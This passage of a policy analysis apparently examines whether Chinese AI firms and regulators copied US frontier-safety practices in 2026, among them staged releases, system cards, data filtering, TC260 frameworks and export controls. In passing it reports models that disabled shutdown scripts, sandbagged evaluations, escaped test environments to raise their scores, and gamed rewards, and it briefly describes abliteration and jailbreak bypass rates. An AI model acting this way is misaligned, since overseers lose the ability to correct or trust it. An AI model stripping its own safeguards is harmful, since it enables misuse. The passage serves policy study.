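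| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and monitoring on the developer's servers | Offensive cyber material removed from training data |
| Release decision | Results compared with thresholds in a safety framework | No threshold that would have stopped release |
| Timing | Published with the model | Promised for the days after launch, with the weights |

The most serious gap concerns the release decision. Readers of an OpenAI card can look up what the company has promised to do at each level of risk. Tencent was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. Its card gives Hy4's test results but not what result would have led Tencent to withhold the weights.

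The card's later publication date matters less because the important date for an open-weight release is when people can download the model. Tencent promised in its launch announcement to release the weights and the card together, so people could read about the risks by then.

Thorbecke doesn't name the outside evaluators or report what they found. Both matter in judging the card, because a nominally independent evaluator can still depend on the developer for money, access and time. Tencent used the American term "system card" in its English announcement, but that shows only that its English writers knew the term. In the statement Reuters quotes, Tencent says it recognises the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and is committed to a more responsible approach, but it names no foreign company or standard.

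Tencent was more relaxed about loss of control. In the same announcement, it presents Hy4 as moving into the "next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and says the model had already optimised the training infrastructure for smaller models. Tencent advertised this ability as a product feature, although many safety researchers treat it as a warning sign.

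The new precautions also could not apply to copies of an earlier version of the model, Hy4 preview. Tencent (2026) had released it with open weights on 28 August, ten weeks earlier, so anyone who downloaded it can use whatever capabilities it has. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *Hy4 Preview*, Tencent built its training data with in-house experts, including security specialists.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

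Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek paid outside evaluators to examine the risk of people losing control of V4 Pro. This resembles the outside testing that American developers arrange before a major release, and it covers a risk that the Chinese commitments barely mention. DeepSeek had reportedly run tests for self-replication before without publishing them, but this time outsiders did the testing and the public learned of it.

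We can learn little from the assessment about how DeepSeek releases models, though. Thorbecke doesn't mention the result or any effect on when or how the company released V4 Pro, and she doesn't say that DeepSeek was following anyone. DeepSeek may have had its own reasons to worry. In October, Concordia AI published a brief on how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score by cheating on its task.

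Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Of these precautions, only keeping a model closed gives a developer the same lasting control that Anthropic has over Mythos. It also has the most obvious commercial motive. ChinaTalk had observed in July that Chinese developers were starting to close their models to make money, and it cited Qwen, Alibaba's model family, as an example. Thorbecke reports no safety reason for Alibaba's choice, and without one the choice can't count as a copied safety practice, even if it makes misuse harder.

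### Resemblance and delay

The five cases follow different American practices, and the delays vary enormously:

| Chinese case | Nearest US practice | Delay | Foreign example in reported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, August | Restricted access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Four months | Tang's letter alludes to one |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Fable 5, with limits on dangerous uses, June 2026 | Four months | None |
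| Hy4, November | Public reporting and independent testing, pledged in July 2023 | Over three years | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by November | Independent testing, pledged in July 2023 | Over three years | None |
| Alibaba's flagship, by November | Strongest models kept closed, a long-standing habit at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years | None |

Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 came almost three months before the first major Chinese system card with outside tests of frontier risks. If Chinese companies mainly copied what they could see, the card should have come first, because system cards had been public for years and a company can write one without holding back a product. The lag behind US practice also looks much longer if it is counted from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse.

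Chinese developers may have seen little use for either practice until their models became more dangerous. A report on whether a model can help hackers is of little use if the model is bad at hacking. By the second half of 2026, Chinese models were good enough for the question to matter. All five cases fall within about four months of one another, which fits a shared reaction to new capabilities better than five separate decisions to imitate. The timing would also fit domestic pressure. The day before Zhipu's announcement, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described Chinese policy as moving towards security reviews for open models with frontier capabilities.

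Imitation within China could produce the same pattern. Inferential Gap predicted that Zhipu's staged release would put pressure on other Chinese developers with similarly capable models, and Moonshot and Tencent acted within three months. If Zhipu took its idea from Anthropic and the other two took theirs from Zhipu, the American example had more influence than their statements show. But neither Moonshot nor Tencent staged its release as Zhipu did, so they copied at most the concern and chose their own remedy.

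### When the last stage is open to everyone

Anthropic kept control of Mythos at every stage of Glasswing, whereas Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights. Hall concludes more broadly, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that developers control.

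The classifier and the reasoning monitor that protect GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's servers do not come with the download. The downloaded model is protected only by its own training to refuse harmful requests, and people can remove that protection. One technique, called abliteration, takes fairly little compute: someone identifies the internal patterns associated with refusal and suppresses them, without retraining the model. Inferential Gap notes that Zhipu did not say whether its review would include tests of a model altered in this way. Three months later, Zhipu staff helped write guidance with Concordia AI that recommends such tests.

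Staged release of an open model therefore gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get the tool that finds them. Two weeks is very little time for this when the tool has already found more than 1,000 serious flaws. Glasswing's partners had months. The defenders who most needed the head start may not have had it. GLM-5.3 found flaws in operating systems made by Apple, Google and Microsoft, but the partners known to have worked with it were Chinese, and the three American companies had to rely on Zhipu to report what it found. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in 2025, which makes Western organisations wary of working with the company.

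A delay also lets the developer discover that a model is too dangerous to publish, but this helps only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. Zhipu made publication conditional on its safety evaluations but also announced a date two weeks away, and a company will find it hard to miss a date it has promised to customers. Inferential Gap prefers the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, which says its release stages do not automatically end with publishing the weights.

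Interconnects is more pessimistic and argues that this type of safety "barely matters" once open weights are coming, because another model would spread hacking ability if GLM-5.3 didn't. Models with these abilities are also getting smaller, which makes them easier to modify and run. This is a good argument against expecting much from one company's two-week delay, and a company that waits alone mostly loses users to the others. But if every leading open-weight developer waited several months, defenders would have that much longer before any such model became freely available, so the argument is weaker against delay in general.

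Moonshot and Tencent found a precaution better suited to open weights, which was to keep hacking material out of the training data. Teaching a model to refuse after it has learned to hack leaves the ability in place for an attacker to unlock. If the model never saw the material, there is less to unlock, and the attacker has to supply data and computing power to teach it. This makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, because K3.1 Pro kept the general coding skills that hacking builds on and still solved four-fifths of Moonshot's test.

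Filtering also hinders defenders. Security teams use reverse engineering to understand malicious software and penetration testing to find holes in their own systems, and Tencent removed material on both. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for this kind of defensive work after the July attack. A small hospital that downloads Tencent's filtered model will get it without the removed material, which an attacker with enough money can add back by retraining.

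The American safeguards that still work after a developer publishes a model are therefore those it applies beforehand: testing, honest reporting, changes to the training data and a decision not to publish.

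## Do US laws, or their absence, change Chinese rules?

A government can require every developer to take measures that would otherwise be voluntary, such as testing a model, filtering its training data or keeping its weights private. If Chinese officials took ideas from American law, US influence would therefore reach even companies whose staff have never read an American system card. But officials have had less to copy than companies have, because no American statute on frontier models was in force before 2026.

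### Three frameworks in three years

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest record of official Chinese thinking on AI risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. Each version lists risks and suggests countermeasures but is not binding.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Non-experts could design or obtain weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists could learn about such weapons from AI | Attackers could order complex cyberattacks in plain language or build autonomous cyberweapons |
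| Open models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Criminals could train malicious models more easily | Users can remove the safeguards, and no repair reaches every copy |
| Loss of control | AI might one day try to seize control from humans | Humans should keep the final decision, with emergency "circuit breakers" | Models have resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken into real systems |

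The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework covers weapons and loss of control in a sentence or two each.

Version 2.0 went further on both. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find its remedy for those risks unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Under the more concrete remedy for weapons, developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. A year later Moonshot and Tencent did much the same with hacking material, and they could have taken the method from Version 2.0 as well as from any foreign source.

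In a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

Agents are the main new subject of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework warns that an agent might have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its task, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false memories. An appendix covers how to manage these risks. TC260 also observes that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction go beyond what people can foresee and control. The warning seems to have had little effect on Tencent, which seven weeks later was advertising recursive self-improvement as a selling point of Hy4.

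In Version 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models as well as open ones. It objects that the makers of closed models set the safety rules alone and that outsiders can hardly audit the models. This is a natural complaint from China, whose developers publish their weights and compete mainly with companies that don't.

### Borrowed wording, borrowed incidents

One passage of version 1.0 very probably has an American source. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a class of potentially dangerous models. One example was a model that might make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next was a model that might automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

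Less than a year later, TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its next example was cyberweapons that discover and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The four verbs appear in the same sequence in the Chinese original (设计、合成、获取、使用), so the resemblance to the American order did not come from translation. The shared verbs and second example are hard to explain unless the drafters drew on that order or something based on it. The concern about non-experts would be weaker evidence on its own, because anyone writing about AI and weapons might raise it.

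TC260 therefore did draw on a US government text, but only to describe the danger. It did not copy the requirement in Biden's order that developers of such models report their safety tests to the federal government. The December 2024 commitments similarly left out the Seoul thresholds.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but TC260 kept the borrowed idea in its guidance and expanded on it that September.

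"Trustworthy AI", another prominent idea in version 2.0, is foreign but not especially American. A Chinese expert told China Daily that the framework aligned China with international norms such as trustworthy AI. The European Union published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a white paper on it in 2021.

In version 3.0, the American influence comes from incidents. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, and models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately did badly. Palisade Research, an American group, had reported the shutdown behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. TC260 also describes models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to raise their scores. It names no company, but the description closely matches what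 OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before TC260 published the new version.

If so, Chinese officials learned from an American failure within weeks. They needed someone in the United States to disclose what had happened, but they did not need an American law.

The language of human control has older domestic origins, since the science ministry was already demanding it in 2021. Version 3.0 also treats US policy as a danger. Among the risks to AI safety, TC260 lists "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which almost certainly refers to the United States.

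### How guidance becomes binding

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects the new framework to matter even though companies may ignore it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he describes it as a benchmark regulators may use when overseeing AI products.

Parts of the framework can also become formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

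Rules may not come equally fast for every risk. Labelling serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling information, which Sheehan and Singer identify as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. They give no example of a warning about weapons or loss of control becoming a binding requirement.

The methods for checking compliance are also unfinished. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data centre told the broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

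A general AI law has made less progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025. The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has called for stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment sets no capability thresholds and doesn't specify when a developer must stop.

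### American statutes as possible models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The White House followed with an executive order in June 2026, and a month later ChinaTalk judged that the federal government now had what amounted to a licensing regime for frontier models.

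Chinese officials and scholars do not appear to cite any of the three as a model. SB 53 does come up in unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article by a participant in such meetings. But it is the Americans who mention it, when Chinese participants say the United States has basically no AI regulation.

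The content of Chinese rules doesn't suggest silent copying either. SB 53's most distinctive requirement is that companies publish a framework outsiders can hold them to. But Chinese registration requires companies to show their test results to the regulator, and the system of checks proposed with version 3.0 also relies mainly on regulators. A Chinese rule requiring developers to publish their own danger thresholds would be much better evidence of Californian influence, but no such rule exists.

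SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it may be too early to see any effect on Chinese rules. The law could also influence China indirectly, by exposing accidents that Chinese officials learn from. But developers send their incident reports to California, which is due to publish only anonymised summaries, so foreign readers will learn less from them than they did from the Hugging Face attack.

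In two areas China acted before the United States:

- **Registration.** China's registration rules took effect in August 2023, almost three years before the White House order.
- **Labelling.** Chinese rules on deepfakes have required labels since January 2023. Six months later, seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and that promise was voluntary.

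The American licensing regime resembles Chinese registration more closely than Chinese registration resembles any earlier American rule. That resemblance doesn't establish that Washington copied Beijing, because fear of Mythos explains the American change well enough. Nor does resemblance establish that China copied the US when China is the second to adopt a rule.

### Export controls on AI hacking tools

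On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exporting technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malicious code, according to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). Exporting technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need permission, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

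The draft could also restrict models themselves if they have 2 trillion parameters or more, or certain world-leading capabilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

The proposed controls are the closest China has come to a binding rule on a frontier risk, but they have large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, so a foreign attacker could rent a model that a Chinese company is barred from sending abroad. The controls would also exempt technology that is already public, including GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

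It is less certain whether the export rule would cover new open-weight models. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If first publishing a model's weights counts as an export, officials could stop a dangerous release before it became irreversible. If it doesn't, the rule would control sales to foreign customers but not open publication, the main route for misuse.

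The Chinese draft has American precedents. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, exempting published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Chinese draft also has a size limit and exempts what is already public, but it measures size in parameters, while the American rule counted the computation used in training. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it later lifted.

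Chinese drafters may well have studied the American rule, but export laws commonly exempt public information. The ministry has revised its list several times since 2001 and calls the latest revision routine. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the proposal "can be seen as a response" to Western countries' demands for technological sovereignty.

That would be retaliation or competition, and neither is a likely reason for a safety practice to spread to a rival. Security and commercial motives are also hard to separate here. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne adds that Mythos had worried Beijing about cyberattacks, and cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed possible limits on foreign access to the country's best models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance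 and Zhipu. A government that only wanted to protect a national asset might consider the same limits.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while they wait for the final list.

### Why should a country without a federal law lead?

US inaction could matter as much as US rules. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider China's AI governance fairly comprehensive and point out that the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety. Others argue that if Americans truly feared frontier models, they would regulate at home first and stop racing ahead.

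American participants answer that US states regulate AI and that existing consumer and cybersecurity laws apply to it. They say the United States is not ignoring practical concerns such as privacy and copyright, but that frontier models create new kinds of risk, which governments must address before a disaster happens.

Both sides of the debate over whether US inaction holds back Chinese regulation have a point, because they are discussing different risks. China did not wait for the US before writing detailed, binding rules on what chatbots may say. But it has only guidance on biological weapons and loss of control, and there the lack of a US law gives Chinese officials an easy reason to wait.

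Chinese opponents of stricter AI rules can point to the lack of a US federal law, but that may not be their real reason. Singer attributed the missing thresholds in the December 2024 commitments to China's desire for AI to drive growth, and a US law would not change that motive. It would at least remove the argument. It would also give Washington a stronger interest in Chinese rules if, as Geopolitechs expects, mandatory reviews slowed American releases and helped Chinese developers catch up. Chinese observers may notice that interest and trust American safety proposals even less.

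If US regulation can influence Chinese rules, US deregulation could too. The best test so far is Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order. After it, TC260 published two more frameworks, each with more on extreme risks than the last. China's draft AI law did disappear from the legislative plan in 2025, the year the United States loosened its policy, but China's desire for growth explains that at least as well.

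Anthropic and other leading American developers have also weakened their pledges to pause, and the Future of Life Institute criticised them for it in its summer 2026 index. The Chinese complaints in Geopolitechs concern chip restrictions, the lack of a federal law and the pace of the race, and don't mention company pledges. Chinese developers also had few such pledges to weaken, since only the three Seoul signatories had ever promised to stop at a threshold.

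### Rejecting the proposal, adopting the rule

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. His essay also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

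TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework on the same day, and warned in it that self-improving AI might escape human control. So one arm of the Chinese government rejected an American's proposal while another endorsed part of the reasoning behind it. The timing was a coincidence, since TC260 had scheduled the release for the opening of China's cybersecurity week and must have written the text earlier.

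In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen explained the framework and then responded to an unnamed American technology executive who wanted companies to slow down and considered a Chinese lead a threat to US national security. Wen called the argument one-sided and said there was no necessary link between China's progress and American security. He also recommended that countries learn from each other's rules.

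The combination makes sense because an international proposal has costs that a domestic rule doesn't. Geopolitechs lists several Chinese worries:

- Checking whether a company has kept an agreement might require access to its weights and training data, which foreign intelligence services could exploit.
- A later Congress or president might abandon the American side of the bargain and accuse China of breaking its own.
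- An agreement between two powers might weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations.

None of these applies when Chinese officials inspect Chinese companies under rules that they can change themselves. A joint slowdown also threatens whoever is behind because it could preserve the leader's advantage, while a domestic rule on agents or hacking tools does not. If Singer is right that ideas gain legitimacy in China through Chinese roots, publicly rejecting the American version of a rule may even make a similar Chinese one easier to adopt.

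The Foreign Ministry's statements are weak evidence about whether American ideas have influenced Chinese rules, because the ministry addresses foreign governments and people outside it write the standards.

The three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 produced little that could influence a developer. Before the first, in Beijing in May, the two governments were considering regular talks on AI. Officials held a first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Washington summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The governments did agree on further talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the summit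 as having no major breakthroughs.

In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

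The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement there to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one. Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the leaders met, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

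By the end of 2026, Xi, in contrast, was asking his American counterpart for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". TC260 had used almost the same words in its September framework, and the commerce ministry had used them in October to defend the export controls.

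## Is the resemblance imitation, or a common response to the same dangers?

Chinese officials could have arrived at "human control" independently, as could Chinese companies that delayed a release or filtered their training data. Four explanations compete with imitation. The first is common cause, meaning that Chinese models became dangerous enough to need precautions that American models already needed. The second is pressure from Beijing. Third, companies may have commercial motives, such as winning foreign customers, pleasing investors or avoiding US sanctions. Fourth, they may want to look responsible to a foreign audience, whether or not their work changes.

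All of these would make Chinese practice look more American. But they lead to different predictions about when companies will act, how they will word their promises, who will go first, what they will leave out and what reasons they will give.

In the table, ✓ marks evidence that fits a prediction and ✗ marks evidence against it. "Pledges" are the commitments of December 2024. "Frameworks" are the ones that Chinese institutions wrote and the ones that companies failed to write. "Disclosure" is the scarcity of published test results before autumn 2026, and "releases" are the five cases from August to November 2026. Cells omit items that provide little evidence either way.

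| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who goes first | What is left out | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Soon after the US step (✓ pledges; ✗ disclosure) | American phrases and structure (✓ pledges, frameworks) | Companies closest to the US debate (✓ releases; ✗ frameworks) | Only what outsiders can't see (✗ pledges, disclosure) | An American example (✓ frameworks; ✗ releases) |
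| Common cause | Once Chinese models are dangerous (✓ disclosure, releases; ✗ pledges) | Independent descriptions of the danger (✓ releases; ✗ pledges) | Developers of the most dangerous models (✓ releases; ✗ pledges) | Measures against remote dangers (✓ pledges, disclosure) | The model's abilities (✓ releases) |
| Pressure from Beijing | After an official signal (✓ pledges, releases) | Official risk categories (✓ pledges; ✗ releases) | Companies that officials approach (✓ pledges) | Whatever regulators don't require (✓ disclosure; ✗ releases) | Rules or official requests (✗ releases) |
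| Commercial motives | Around launches, share sales or sanctions threats (✓ releases) | Benefits to customers (✓ releases) | Companies with the most foreign business (✗ pledges) | Whatever costs sales (✓ pledges, releases; ✗ disclosure) | Usefulness and trust (✓ releases) |
| Display | Around summits and conferences (✓ pledges, frameworks; ✗ releases) | Foreign terms, mainly in English (✗ pledges) | Institutions that meet foreigners most (✓ frameworks) | Costly work, but not documents (✗ disclosure) | International responsibility (✓ pledges) |

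### No explanation fits everything

Imitation best explains the wording of Chinese developers' safety documents. It explains least well why such documents have been missing, since companies that simply copied the leading American developers would have published system cards years earlier.

The shared-danger explanation fits the releases better. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group makes the general argument in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Lu argues that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. Chinese developers also began to have incidents. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits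 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But a shared danger can't explain why a mobile operator signed a safety pledge in December 2024, or why that pledge followed an American list.

Pressure from Beijing explains the lack of published tests better than it explains the releases. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes "a funny inverse" in which Chinese developers face so many government requirements that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks, while American developers historically faced few and put their effort into voluntary testing. But no known rule required Moonshot to filter out hacking material or Tencent to publish outside evaluations.

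Chinese developers have a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers. Asia Society reports that Chinese users pay little for text models, so foreign use has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers. But this didn't lead them to publish many system cards. The threat of sanctions is a weaker motive, since a safety framework would not have settled the dispute over distillation. China's commerce ministry responded to the threats by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

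Several of the pledges and frameworks came out at or shortly before international meetings, which fits the idea that Chinese developers adopted them to look responsible to an international audience. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. But companies trying to look responsible should also have published attractive safety reports, and Chinese companies published few.

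The companies' silence about American examples is weak evidence against imitation. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to distil its models. These companies would gain little by crediting Anthropic for any safety practices they copied.

### Why did Z.ai delay GLM-5.3?

Zhipu (Z.ai) gave a reason for delaying GLM-5.3, and the delay had an obvious American precedent. The difficulty is that nearly every possible cause appeared within the same few months of 2026:

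- In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.
- In May, Chinese legal experts proposed different release rules for different levels of open-source AI.
- In June and early July, the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.
- On 22 June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2.
- On 11 July, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote to staff about models abroad whose release developers had delayed because of risk.
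- In late July, US officials raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation.
- On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks.

The June release of GLM-5.2 helps to separate these causes. Zhipu advertised the model as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis. The company released it despite the American precedent and the ministry's talks, which had probably begun by then.

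Zhipu's models improved sharply at hacking between June and August. According to Zhipu's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105. With six hours, they solved 39 and 130. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published in July without announcing a safety review, solved 36 in two hours and 70 in six. So Zhipu added the delay when its model could solve roughly two to three times as many of these tasks as the best-known Chinese alternative. We would expect this pattern if developers were responding to the same dangers, because the precaution followed the ability rather than the American announcement.

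At least one outside expert had thought China might find models that approached the risks of Mythos too dangerous to release, especially in open form. Five weeks before Zhipu's announcement, Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, said that China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open-weight models approached that level of risk (Shen 2026, South China Morning Post). Zhipu shared the concern but published the weights anyway.

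Zhipu had some warning of the danger, and some time to think about how to release a model that was better at hacking. It writes in the model card that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Both can be true, since the largest gains were in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

But developers can respond to the same danger in different ways. Moonshot responded to the same kind of risk by removing hacking material from its training data. Zhipu could have done that, published the weights with a warning, or kept them private. Instead, it chose a release much like Project Glasswing, with early access for defenders. OpenAI was also giving its most advanced models to a limited number of partners first, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited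 for-Is Here* (2026).

The American example is a more likely source for this method than the older custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. That custom is common among security researchers, so a developer working with security firms might have thought of "defenders first" on its own. But it concerns individual flaws, and Glasswing was the prominent recent case of applying the idea to a whole model. Tang's letter also shows that he was following such delays abroad.

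Zhipu copied only the temporary part of US practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its two-week hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found the model's safeguards weak. In their simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and it has the advantage of guarding Claude on its own servers. Still, a company driven only by fear of misuse would probably have waited longer.

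Commercial interests explain the short wait better. Zhipu relies on open weights to attract users, and it wanted to sell this model as a defensive tool. Tang described it as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA, a technology news site. US sanctions were a smaller concern because Zhipu had been on the American trade blacklist since 2025. The people Asia Society's contributors met in Shanghai asked for removals from the list more often than for any other concession, so Zhipu may have hoped to get off it. But a two-week delay was unlikely to achieve that.

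### Was Zhipu responding to Beijing?

Zhipu attended the commerce ministry's meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. Participants discussed limits on advanced models, both closed and more open, including some not yet released. By 22 July the consultations also covered training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

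The timing fits official pressure, but Zhipu released GLM-5.3 to the whole world two weeks after its announcement, even though officials were considering how to keep the best models from foreigners. Leaders of Chinese AI companies also told Asia Society in July that the government wasn't pressing them to close their weights. Asia Society suggests that the companies may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower than a general ban. If Reuters' sources are right, Zhipu did know about the plans.

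Zhipu may instead have been trying to avoid a future rule. Under the legal experts' proposal in May, developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The proposal would ban the release of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to China. A company that reviews its own model for two weeks can argue that a ban is unnecessary. This is plausible, but no public document shows that Zhipu reasoned this way.

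Both explanations most likely apply: Zhipu acted because of the jump in hacking ability and took its method from the American example. Commercial interests probably kept the delay short, and the talks in Beijing may have made the company more careful. Without Glasswing, Zhipu would still have had a dangerous model in August, but it might have published the weights at once with a warning.

### Mythos as a threat

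The United States also influenced China by building Mythos. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, concluded that China needed its own Mythos.

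These people were reacting to an American capability rather than an American safety practice. They would have had at least as much reason to worry if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. A Chinese precaution that followed the alarm over Mythos is not necessarily a copy of Project Glasswing.

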